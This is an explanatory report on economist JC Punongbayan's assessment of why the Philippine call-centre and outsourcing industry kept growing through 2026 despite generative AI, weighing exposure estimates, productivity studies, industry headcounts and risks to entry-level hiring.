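# JC Punongbayan on generative AI and Philippine call-centre jobs

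## The outsourcing industry and the alarm over generative AI, 2023 to 2025

JC Punongbayan is a Filipino economist and an associate professor at the University of the Philippines School of Economics. He works on education, inflation, Philippine economic history and causal inference (methods for separating the effect of one thing from everything else that happened at the same time). According to the school, he has written two books, on the economy under Ferdinand Marcos and under Rodrigo Duterte, and has held two visiting fellowships at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore. He has also written a column, "In This Economy", for the news site Rappler since 2016. It is mostly about government policy. In April 2025, for example, he complained in *Trump's tariffs and Marcos' radio silence* that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had still not announced a trade strategy.

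Punongbayan does not specialise in outsourcing. The closest work in his academic CV (Punongbayan, 2025) is a master's thesis on how the supply of Filipino nurses responds to demand from abroad. This report's account of his view rests on a single article, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), in which he asks why Philippine outsourcing was still growing in November 2026 when many people had expected artificial intelligence to shrink it. Those expectations formed mainly between 2023 and 2025, and they are hard to judge without some idea of what the industry does.

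### What the industry sells, and to whom

The outsourcing industry consists of Philippine firms that do customer service, back-office and IT work for mostly foreign clients. Its official name is "information technology and business process management", or IT-BPM, but Filipinos usually call it BPO, for business process outsourcing. A bank or an airline in the United States may hand over its telephone helpline, bookkeeping, personnel records or part of its software development. The contact-centre segment, which handles customers' calls, chats and related processes, has nearly 89 per cent of the industry's workers, according to The Manila Times' *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026), so questions about AI and Philippine outsourcing are mostly about call centres.

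Around 70 per cent of the work comes from North America, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), so a large part of the workforce works at night to match American hours. Paul Ponce, a call-centre agent in Greater Manila, told CNA that the job had let him send four children to a private school and that his family could now afford to buy a house.

Lower wages explain why the work left the United States, but not why so much of it went to the Philippines rather than other low-wage countries. Saritha Rai, a Bloomberg reporter, gave the usual answer in BNN Bloomberg's *Humans and AI bots blur in the world's call center capital* (2024): Filipinos know American culture well and speak English with a more American accent than most people in Asia. The industry grew rapidly in the 2000s. By 2010 it employed more than half a million people and the Philippines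 had overtaken India as the world's call-centre capital, according to Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

The Philippine economy now depends heavily on outsourcing. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors economies in East and Southeast Asia, put the industry's 2024 workforce at 1.8 million, or 3.8 per cent of all employment, and its revenue at $38 billion, or 8.2 per cent of GDP. The comparison with GDP somewhat overstates the industry's share of the economy, because revenue includes what firms spend on rent, software and equipment, while GDP counts only the value they add. Outsourcing brings in about 64 per cent of the country's earnings from exported services, and AMRO ranks it second only to remittances from Filipinos working abroad as a source of foreign exchange.

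In *Will AI kill our BPOs?*, published in July 2025, the economist Cielito Habito put the two sources at $38 billion each and observed that together they make up for the country's very poor record in exporting goods. He added that call-centre companies rent offices, and their staff shop, commute and eat out, often at hours when few others do, so property, retail, transport and restaurants all depend on the industry to some degree. A fall in outsourcing would therefore eliminate jobs outside the industry as well as within it, and leave the country shorter of dollars.

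### The alarm of 2023

Worry about AI in call centres predates ChatGPT. Senate of the Philippines' *Bam to schools* (2017) records that at a Senate hearing in August 2017, a union body said AI would affect around 60 per cent of work, especially in outsourcing. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), the trade body for the whole industry, spoke of about 40,000 lost contact-centre jobs. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. AI can affect most of the work in a call centre and still eliminate only a small part of the jobs. People repeatedly confused the two measures in the following years.

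The new round of alarm began on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Senator Risa Hontiveros asked the Department of Trade and Industry to help outsourcing workers keep up with AI. As Inquirer's *Call center AI and the Philippine BPO sector* later recounted, she cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI would save clients $80 billion in call-centre labour costs by 2026, which amounted to a forecast of lost work. If the industry disappeared, Hontiveros said, "a pathway to entry into the middle class will also disappear".

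Six weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, and Joshua Vargas made the case for alarm at length in Rappler. Vargas was then a final-year student at Yale-NUS College in Singapore, writing a thesis on how remote work was changing Philippine outsourcing and the cities that depend on it. He began with ChatGPT's limitations. It accepted only text, had no information from after 2021, and sometimes made things up. GPT-4 could also interpret images, and in Microsoft's search engine Bing it could look up current information. OpenAI's technical paper described the model finding a chemical compound, locating a supplier and placing the order. That last example matters most for call centres, because an agent who can change a booking or issue a refund is much more useful than one who can only answer questions. Vargas noted that one company had already put GPT-4 into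 a chatbot built to do many of a customer service agent's tasks.

He named customer service as the work most obviously at risk, then accounting, web development and medical transcription, and he also worried about the "virtual assistants" who work from home directly for employers overseas. His argument includes two ways that jobs could be lost, though he does not separate them. In the first, a chatbot takes over the work of a Filipino agent. In the second, AI makes a worker in the client's own country so productive that the client no longer sends the work abroad. Vargas's example was a program that turned a napkin sketch into a website. A team in the United States or Singapore with such a tool would have little reason to outsource the basic work. The second way seems to have received less attention, and it may be harder to see in practice because the contract never arrives, so nobody in Manila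 loses a job on a particular day.

The essay gives no evidence that any of this had happened, as Vargas acknowledged. He wrote that AI call-centre services were already on sale but had not yet changed employment in any obvious way, and that he might be overstating the risk. His argument about the country's dependence on outsourcing was stronger, and it does not depend on what one thinks of GPT-4. He described an industry with 1.44 million workers and almost $30 billion in revenue, which had filled Manila's new office districts and supported cities such as Bacolod after the decline of sugar. He also cited a 2012 warning from the Asian Development Bank about the country's weak industrial base and its reliance on outsourcing for growth. He therefore proposed more productive farming, better-paid and better-trained teachers, and less property development based on the assumption that a single industry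 will last forever.

The industry's trade body, the Contact Center Association of the Philippines, took the opposite view. By late June it had said that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, speech, images or code on request, would be good for the sector, according to the Inquirer's *AI's impact on the Philippines* (2023). The association has clients to reassure and recruits to attract, so its optimism is weak evidence, though it carries some weight because its members were buying the software and could see what it did. But a firm can profit from AI by serving the same customers with fewer agents, so agents may not share in the sector's gains.

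Workers were less optimistic. Mylene Cabalona, who had been taking calls for foreign companies since 2010, told Context that multinationals had come to the Philippines for its skill in customer care, "and that's the first to be displaced by AI". In September Sanjay Sarma, head of the Asia School of Business in Malaysia, said in CNN Philippines' *PH Urged to Cash in on Artificial Intelligence* that AI was going to replace jobs in the Philippines, and that the country should accept this and aim to lead the world in using AI in call centres. On his reasoning, some people would lose their jobs whatever the country chose, and its choice was about who would set the terms. By December Arjo Atayde, a congressman from Quezon City, had filed a bill in the House of Representatives to regulate AI and automation in the workplace, according to Manila Bulletin's *Atayde's bill to help Pinoys keep jobs amid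 rise of AI* (2023).

Most of the arguments in 2023 were about text. They spread to speech in 2024, after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that talks. That June, the Inquirer reported a comment by Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, that the model could change its tone and speed and respond to the emotion in a speaker's voice. If Rai is right that accent and manner brought the work to the Philippines, this was a more direct threat than a better chatbot, because a machine can have whatever accent the client prefers.

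In the same year, Avasant, a firm that advises companies on outsourcing, estimated that the Philippines could lose up to 300,000 outsourcing jobs to AI within five years, about one in six of AMRO's 1.8 million workers. The figure is a consultancy's projection, and "up to" makes it an upper limit rather than the outcome Avasant thought most likely. It can be read as a gross or a net loss. If it is gross, the industry could lose an average of 60,000 simple telephone support jobs a year while hiring more people than that for other work, so total employment would rise even though the estimate was correct. If it is net, it implies a workforce of about 1.5 million by 2029, which can be checked against the annual headcount.

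### Exposure, complementarity and the IMF's 14 per cent

The most careful estimate of the period was *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), a working paper published that February by Cucio and Hennig, two researchers at the International Monetary Fund. Its views are theirs and not the Fund's, although newspapers tend to attribute them to "the IMF". The paper sorts existing jobs by how AI could affect them and does not try to predict how many will be lost.

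The sorting relies on two scores for each occupation. Exposure is how much of the occupation's work AI can perform. Complementarity is how likely AI is to support workers in an exposed occupation rather than replace them. Judges and call-centre agents are both highly exposed because they spend the day reading, listening and composing answers, and AI can do much of that work. But a judge's mistake can put an innocent person in prison, so the public will probably insist that a human answer for the decision and that AI only help with research and drafting. This gives the judge's job high complementarity. The agent's job has lower complementarity because a mistake such as giving a customer the wrong delivery date can be corrected by a colleague the next morning. IMF economists base complementarity scores on features of a job such as the seriousness of errors, the amount of face-to-face contact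 and the length of training.

Cucio and Hennig then joined the scores to the individual records of the Philippine labour force survey, which asks people about their occupation, industry, schooling and pay. The scores describe occupations and the survey describes people, so the combination shows both how many Filipinos are in each position and who they are. About 36 per cent of jobs turn out to be highly exposed. Of those, 61 per cent are also highly complementary, which leaves 39 per cent that are not. The rest is multiplication:

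| Group | Calculation | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Not highly exposed | 100% − 36% | 64% |
| Highly exposed, high complementarity | 36% × 0.61 | about 22% |
| Highly exposed, low complementarity | 36% × 0.39 | about 14% |

The last row is the group at risk of displacement, which means that AI does the work and a job is lost or never created. Outsourcing has a higher share of its jobs in this group than any other sector, and The Manila Times singles out call centres within it. The most exposed workers are young, urban, college-educated and well paid, and more often women than men. Many call-centre employees fit this description, which is roughly the opposite of how people picture workers affected by automation in factories and farms.

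Most of the Filipinos whom the IMF method places at risk work outside the outsourcing industry, although that industry has the highest proportion of jobs at risk. AMRO's figures imply total employment of about 47 million, so the 14 per cent in the low-complementarity group amounts to some 6.6 million jobs. Even if every outsourcing job were in that group, which is surely not the case, the industry would account for little more than a quarter of it. The at-risk workers in other industries get far less attention.

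The 14 per cent figure was circulating before the working paper came out, because an IMF report had included it in December 2024. In January 2025 the Federation of Free Workers, a union federation, warned that nearly 14 per cent of the workforce, about five million people, faced a near-term risk of displacement. The Manila Times (2025) repeated the claim that October, alongside the IMF's more guarded finding. The federation's percentage matches the IMF's, but "near-term" does not come from the scores, which don't show when, or whether, a job in the low-complementarity group will be lost.

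PIDS's *MBC urges gov't to ensure Filipino workers with job security*, a news item about the Makati Business Club, contains an error in the opposite direction. It compares the 14 per cent of jobs at risk with the "more than 50 percent" that are highly complementary, as if both were shares of all jobs. The second figure is almost certainly a share of the highly exposed jobs only. As a share of all jobs it would be 22 per cent, which is much less reassuring.

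Exposure scores would be a poor forecast of job losses even if everyone quoted them correctly, because they leave out several decisions that come between AI being able to do a task and a worker losing a job. A client has to trust the system with its customers, pay to connect it to its own records, wait for a contract to run out and accept the blame when something goes wrong. The scores also don't show whether clients would buy more service if it became cheaper or keep the saving. They may understate the risk too, because they reflect what AI could do when they were drawn up. The systems have improved a great deal since, so occupations that looked safe to Cucio and Hennig may look less so now. Ratings of complementarity may also become outdated, because they depend partly on what people are willing to leave to a machine, which can change.

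The industry in early 2025 shows how wide the gap between exposure and displacement could be. Fortune (2025) reported in January that 56 per cent of firms were adopting AI tools, yet the feared collapse had not come. Two employees told the magazine that the tools made them more efficient but were "not quite there yet" and sometimes proposed solutions that did not apply to the customer's problem. Two people's opinions of the software at that time are thin evidence of its limits. They do fit the possibility that AI had spread through the call centres mainly as an aid to agents, which would be consistent with high exposure and few job losses so far.

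In his November 2026 article, Punongbayan starts from the number of people the industry employs. He cites neither the IMF paper nor Avasant's forecast.

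## Why the industry kept growing: his assessment of November 2026

Punongbayan explains the growth mainly by arguing that AI can take over part of an agent's work without eliminating the job. He thinks the growth gives the Philippines time to prepare, but he does not claim that no one has lost a job to AI.

### What the headcounts cover

He writes in The Straits Times that the whole industry had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. The contact-centre segment had 1.68 million workers, roughly 60,000 more than a year earlier. He writes that these figures "hardly paint an industry being 'wiped out'".

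Both headcounts come from trade bodies. IBPAP counts the whole industry, and the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP), formerly the Contact Center Association, counts the contact centres. CXAP counted 1.62 million workers for 2024 and expects 1.73 million in 2026, as Quiambao (2026) reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*. Trade bodies have an interest in reporting good news, but IBPAP publicly cut its own targets four months before Punongbayan wrote, so it is evidently willing to publish bad news too.

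The date of the figures is a bigger problem than their source, because a 2025 headcount cannot show the effect of AI models released in 2026. The 2026 figures are still projections.

Employment may have grown much faster outside the contact centres than in them in 2025. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, said the whole industry created 80,000 jobs that year, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippines BPOs race to upskill in AI age, says IBPAP chief*. If contact centres added 60,000 of them, the other 20,000 were in the rest of the industry, which employs only about 220,000 people. That would be growth of around 10 per cent. The estimate is rough because it subtracts one association's rounded figure from another's.

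### The research he cites

Punongbayan also draws on research from abroad. In June 2026 the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, reported no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. Its researchers use a monthly survey of US households to measure how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In a Brookings article about an earlier edition of the report, they explained that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk.

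Kelly (2026) reports in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that the mix of jobs has changed along much the same path as it did after computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though slightly faster at first. High exposure to AI also made little difference to how long people stayed unemployed. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a follow-up study that allowed for other differences between exposed and less exposed occupations still found no effect on total employment.

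This is reasonable evidence against mass unemployment in the United States, but it has little bearing on the Philippines. If American employers stopped sending work abroad because AI had made their own staff more productive, as Vargas feared in 2023, American employment would hold steady while Philippine employment fell, and the Budget Lab's data would look much as they do now.

In the International Labour Organization (ILO) review he cites, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) drew on experiments, company data and surveys and concluded that large-scale displacement remains limited. In one survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, about 70 per cent of firms used AI, yet more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In another survey, Korean workers who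 used AI saved 3.8 per cent of their working time but did not, on average, produce more.

The review does not cover the Philippines. Its closest parallel to outsourcing is probably online freelancing, where demand for routine writing and translation skills fell significantly after generative AI spread. Merola and colleagues caution that this market is unusually flexible, so AI may replace people there sooner than in ordinary employment. The Philippine industry may lie somewhere between the two, because clients can end an outsourcing contract more easily than they can lay off permanent staff, but less easily than they can drop a freelancer.

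Punongbayan gives only a few sentences to the study most relevant to his subject. He reports its finding that AI assistance raised customer-support productivity by 15 per cent, with less experienced workers gaining the most. He leaves out that most of the workers studied were in the Philippines.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company's customers were small US businesses, but 89 per cent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The agents received a tool built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The tool monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

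The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so members of the same team received the tool at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in output between agents who had the tool and teammates who did not yet have it. After adjusting only for month and location, they found that agents with the tool resolved 24 per cent more problems per hour. Part of that gap arose because the agents who got the tool were already faster than those who never did. When the researchers followed each agent over time and adjusted for growing experience, the gain fell to 0.30 chats an hour on a base of about two, which is the 15 per cent that Punongbayan quotes.

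Beginners gained much more from the tool than veterans did. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more problems per hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents seem to have learned the habits of good ones from the tool, which its developers had trained to favour the conversations of top performers.

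It is uncertain how far the 15 per cent gain applies elsewhere. The chats in the American study lasted 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time diagnosing a technical fault. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also notes that these conversations were relatively long and complex. The gain could be larger or smaller on a helpline for lost parcels. The tool is also old and could only advise agents.

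Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their study cannot show what happens to total employment. They suggest firms might respond by hiring more novices, or by developing AI that replaces agents altogether. So the study is good evidence that AI made Filipino agents more productive in 2021, but it is not evidence of how many of them a client will want in 2027.

### Tasks, jobs and the missing comparison

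The customer-support study fits Punongbayan's distinction between tasks and jobs. An AI system can help with a conversation while an employee remains responsible for solving the customer's problem. Merola and colleagues similarly treat a job as a bundle of tasks that depend on one another. When separating the tasks would be costly, a firm tends to reorganise the job and keep the worker.

Some call-centre work fits this description better than the rest. In a billing dispute, an agent may have to read the account, work out what went wrong, calm the customer and decide on a refund. Passing the case back and forth between a machine and a person would waste time. A password reset is a single short task, so software can do all of it. The distinction therefore offers less protection to call centres that mostly handle simple requests.

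It also depends on what the client wants from the technology. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025, "I need less heads." He said the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles and left the remaining 5,000 workers to share the work with AI agents.

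Punongbayan accepts that something similar could be happening inside a growing industry. Firms can cut some positions while adding others, and they might have hired more people without automation. An industry total cannot settle either point, because nobody can observe the same year without AI.

The total number of jobs can hold steady even if AI reduces the number of agents needed for the same work, as a hypothetical example (not his) shows. Suppose that 1,000 agents each resolve two problems an hour, or 2,000 in total. If AI raises each agent's output by 15 per cent, to 2.3 problems an hour, the same 2,000 problems need only about 870 agents, or 13 per cent fewer. To keep all 1,000 busy, the company needs 15 per cent more work, or 2,300 problems an hour.

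In practice a tool like this spreads gradually. Suppose instead that output per agent rises by 3 per cent in a year while the volume of work rises by 7 per cent. A contact-centre segment would then grow from 1.62 million workers to about 1.68 million, the figure CXAP reported for 2025. Without the tool, the same volume would have required 1.73 million. The tool would have kept about 50,000 jobs from being created, although total employment rose and perhaps nobody was dismissed.

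The 3 and 7 per cent figures are invented, and other pairs would produce the same headcount, including one in which AI has no effect. The 50,000 figure also rests on the assumption that clients would have bought as much service without AI, even though it would have cost more.

### Whether cheaper service brings more work

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks lower costs explain the growth. He calls it an example of the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Rogelberg quotes Slok's argument that as AI makes call-centre work cheaper, "companies are buying more of it, not less". He says they serve more customers, open more channels and enter markets that were not worth the expense before.

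Punongbayan accepts that Philippine firms with lower costs could win new clients or more work from existing ones. But he adds that demand might increase only slightly, in which case firms could handle it with fewer people.

The disagreement is about how strongly demand responds to price. In the illustration above, a 15 per cent rise in productivity cuts the labour needed for each problem by 13 per cent. If the price also falls by 13 per cent, clients must buy 15 per cent more service for employment to hold steady. If the outsourcing firm keeps half the saving, the price falls by only 6.5 per cent. Clients must still buy 15 per cent more, so their response to price has to be about twice as strong. For Slok's mechanism to create jobs, clients have to be very sensitive to price and firms have to pass on most of the saving.

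Slok's evidence does not establish that. He points out that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million, though that figure looks like the total for the whole outsourcing industry. For most of those years firms did not yet have generative AI, so the industry was growing for other reasons and may simply have continued to grow. He also cites the fall in Philippine unemployment from 9 per cent in 2021 to about 4 per cent in March 2026, but 2021 was a pandemic year, so much of the fall was probably recovery.

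Punongbayan's caution seems better founded, and the industry's own projections support it. CXAP expects contact-centre revenue to rise by more than 5 per cent in 2026, from 2.09 to 2.20 trillion pesos, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026). It expects the workforce to grow by 2.8 per cent. Higher prices may account for some of the difference, but the association evidently does not expect hiring to grow as fast as sales.

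AI could also change which country gets the work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is easier to trade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the chat tool improved agents' English, especially among those outside the United States. This helps Filipino agents, but it may help competitors more. The Philippines' language advantage shrinks if software can give agents in Egypt or Colombia good English.

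Punongbayan sees the best opportunity in more specialised services, such as complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated processes. Madrid likewise expects growth in banking, financial services and healthcare, from centres that multinationals set up in the Philippines to do their own work. If the estimate is right, jobs grew faster outside the contact centres than in them in 2025, which slightly supports this view.

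Supervising automated processes looks like the weakest item on the list. CNA interviewed Peregrina, a quality checker, in a report that Hiru News also carried. When his employer introduced an AI tool to score calls, he checked its results and found many errors. "Now the AI has replaced my job," he said. His checks were useful while the tool was unreliable, and they may have helped make it good enough to work without him.

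### The lower targets for 2028

In 2022 IBPAP set a target of 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026 it replaced this target with a range, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). The last two columns of the table are derived from the published figures.

| | Revenue | Workers | Job growth needed per year from 2025 | Revenue per worker |
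|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.9 million | n/a | about $21,100 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | 9.6% | about $23,600 |
| 2028, revised best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | 4.0% | about $23,600 |
| 2028, revised downside | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | −0.9% | about $23,400 |

Punongbayan correctly calculates that the original target would have needed growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, while the revised best case needs roughly 4 per cent, close to "the reported 3.7% growth in 2025". He concludes that the lower target looks partly like a correction of ambitious expectations and does not by itself show that AI has caused an employment shock.

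He does not say which workforce grew by 3.7 per cent. An increase of 60,000 on 1.62 million is 3.7 per cent, so he is probably comparing contact-centre growth with a target for the whole industry. The mismatch makes little difference. Contact centres have about 89 per cent of the jobs, which implies an industry total of around 1.82 million in 2024. Industry growth in 2025 was then 3.8 per cent using the 1.89 million in Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026), or 4.4 per cent using the rounded 1.9 million.

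A more serious difficulty is that IBPAP expects growth to slow. It projects 1.96 million workers in 2026 and 1.99 million in 2027, increases of about 3.2 and 1.5 per cent. The industry would then have to grow by 7.5 per cent in 2028 to reach 2.14 million. The yearly projections may describe a middle path between the two scenarios, but they make the best case look much less like business as usual than Punongbayan's comparison does.

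The industry gives AI more weight in explaining the cut than Punongbayan does. Madrid attributed the cut to the rapid adoption of AI, changes in buyers' behaviour and stronger competition from countries such as South Africa, Poland and Vietnam. Even before the new figures came out, IBPAP was saying that AI had moved faster than the old plan assumed, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine IT-BPM roadmap gets a rewrite as AI reshapes the sector*. But Madrid also said that AI had not reached a large scale in the industry, and that members had found other work for the entry-level staff it had affected. Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* reported that he called the new targets more "honest", which tends to support Punongbayan's view that the old ones were too high. The two accounts are compatible if AI has mostly led IBPAP to expect less hiring in future and has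 not yet put many people out of work.

The table offers some further support for Punongbayan. IBPAP cut its best-case targets for revenue and jobs by the same proportion, about 14 per cent. If it had concluded that AI would let firms do the same work with far fewer people than it assumed in 2022, it should have cut the jobs target by more than the revenue target. But one would also expect equal cuts if clients used AI themselves and sent less work to the Philippines, because revenue and jobs would fall together.

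Punongbayan does not mention the downside scenario, in which revenue rises by 8 per cent over three years while the workforce shrinks by about 50,000. This omission is serious because the scenario puts figures on his own warning about productivity and weak demand. Revenue per worker rises by 11 or 12 per cent in both scenarios, perhaps partly because of higher prices, so jobs grow only if revenue grows faster than that. IBPAP does not attribute the downside to AI alone. Madrid said it reflects policies that might discourage investors, the supply of talent, the quality of infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business in the country.

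### American restrictions on offshoring

Punongbayan treats political pressure in the United States as a separate threat to hiring. He names the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals by the US Federal Communications Commission to bring call-centre work back to the country. He worries that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect. Since most of the industry's work comes from North America, even a short delay could mean many fewer jobs. Mae Caluya, a Philippine outsourcing executive, expected a difficult time for people in her position, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026).

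Madrid said buyers are taking longer to decide where to invest. This is consistent with such an effect, though he attributed the delay to geopolitics and the wider economy.

Punongbayan wants researchers to study the effect of possible American restrictions separately from that of automation. Headcounts cannot distinguish the two, because firms add no jobs whether a client postpones a contract for fear of what Congress might do or gives the work to a chatbot. Researchers could compare work for American clients with work for British or Australian ones, since AI should affect all of it and American restrictions should affect only the work for American clients.

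The two threats could also reinforce each other. Rogelberg puts average call-centre pay at about $2,866 a month in the United States, compared with $243 to $1,948 in the Philippines. Software that costs too much to replace a Filipino agent may still be cheaper than an American one. A client that moved its calls back to the United States under political pressure might therefore automate many of them, and few of the jobs lost in the Philippines would be replaced by American ones.

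## The workers he thinks most at risk, his proposals and other views

Punongbayan worries more about people who will want call-centre jobs than about those who already have them. He writes in The Straits Times that recruits have traditionally learned on the simpler tasks. If automation removes those tasks and firms put nothing in their place, the industry risks "demanding experienced workers while steadily weakening the means of producing them".

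### Why hiring would weaken before layoffs appear

A new agent might spend the first few months resetting passwords and tracing parcels while learning the client's systems and how to calm an angry caller. Password resets and parcel traces are also the requests that software can most easily handle alone. Alexis Antoniades, an economist who has taught at Georgetown University in Qatar, made a similar argument about other professions at an April 2026 webinar of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a government research body. According to PIDS, he asked where senior lawyers and experienced finance professionals would come from if firms stopped hiring at entry level.

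A call centre that needs fewer agents does not have to dismiss anyone, because some leave every year anyway. A firm with 1,000 agents, of whom 300 leave each year, has to hire 300 to stay the same size. If AI lets it manage with 950, it hires only 250, so the whole reduction falls on applicants, who find a sixth fewer openings.

A fall in hiring may not show up in headcounts. The contact-centre segment added a net 60,000 workers in 2025, so firms must have hired more people than that to replace those who left. If fewer agents quit, firms can hire fewer recruits and still report the same growth. According to a June 2026 column in The Manila Times, about 850,000 Filipinos graduate each year and need a first job, and nobody has published the industry's employment figures by age. Punongbayan therefore uses American data.

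### The Stanford payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the customer-support study that Punongbayan cites. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment by age in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

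Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the rest, and this gap is the study's headline figure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, so the findings are consistent with Punongbayan's view that AI has not caused mass displacement. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, uses customer service representatives as one of two examples of the split between younger and older workers.

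The gap came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been dismissing young staff because of AI, one would expect the opposite. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Young workers' employment shows no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

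Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Punongbayan repeats this warning, with good reason. The exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. But the end of the boom cannot easily explain the later decline, because these occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022 and then kept falling. Education is harder to rule out, because the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points once the economists adjust for each occupation's share of college graduates. That may mean something else has hurt educated young workers, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

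The most serious problem is probably that the payroll records differ from national data. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, others blamed overhiring by technology companies, and Torsten Slok of Apollo pointed to a job market with little hiring or firing. The Stanford economists' results barely change when they adjust for interest rates or leave out technology firms. Slok's explanation accounts for a bad market for young people in general, but less easily for why exposed occupations did worse than others.

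American companies might be hiring fewer young people in customer service because they have moved the work to the Philippines, which would gain jobs as a result. The same pattern appears in occupations that people cannot do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still explain part of the decline in call-centre work. Punongbayan uses the study roughly as a reason to collect Philippine hiring figures by age. It is a good reason to do that, but a poor basis for guessing what those figures would show.

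### How a tool can help novices and still reduce their numbers

Punongbayan mentions that AI assistance helps inexperienced agents most and that hiring of beginners has weakened, but he does not reconcile these findings, which seem to conflict. Both can be true because the customer-support study measured the output of people who already had the job, while the payroll study counted how many people had one.

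Suppose that a call centre receives 600 simple requests a day and that a novice can handle 30, so it employs 20 novices. A tool that suggests replies raises each novice's output by 30 per cent, to 39. The centre now needs about 15. If a chatbot then takes half of the simple requests, it needs about eight. Each remaining novice is much more productive than before, and 12 of the 20 positions have gone. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 30 per cent, which comes from the customer-support study.)

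A firm could instead hire more beginners, who are cheaper. Whether it does depends on how much work is left for people once software handles the easy requests. David Sudolsky runs Boldr, an outsourcing company with offices in the Philippines and three other countries. He said in December 2024 that automation of the lowest-skilled jobs, mostly in e-commerce, had made it harder to hire new people or refill some positions, according to Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat*. He expected the industry to stop adding "hundreds of thousands of jobs" for new graduates.

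### A test on Philippine occupations

Ma. Christina F. Epetia, a senior researcher at the central bank's research academy, and Ralph Joshua P. Macarasig carried out the closest test of Punongbayan's view using Philippine data. Punongbayan does not cite their study. Epetia presented it at his department on 13 March 2026, as announced in UP Diliman's *Labor Market Effects of Artificial Intelligence*.

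Measures of AI exposure usually rely on an American database of the tasks in each occupation. Epetia and Macarasig matched Philippine occupations to it by comparing the wording of the task descriptions, then checked the matches by hand. They used a long-difference regression to relate each occupation's exposure to the change in its wages and employment between 2019 and 2024 (abstract, UP School of Economics, 2026).

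Real wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Across all occupations, exposure was not significantly related to employment growth or to changes in the risk of unemployment. But in occupations with low complementarity, where AI is more likely to replace workers than to help them, greater exposure was associated with slower employment growth and a higher risk of unemployment.

The overall result supports Punongbayan's scepticism about mass job losses. The result for low-complementarity occupations fits his view less well, because the IMF's method puts much call-centre work in that group. That result is still consistent with the rising headcounts, which might have risen faster with less exposure to AI. The results also vary with an occupation's links to the outsourcing industry, though the abstract does not give the direction.

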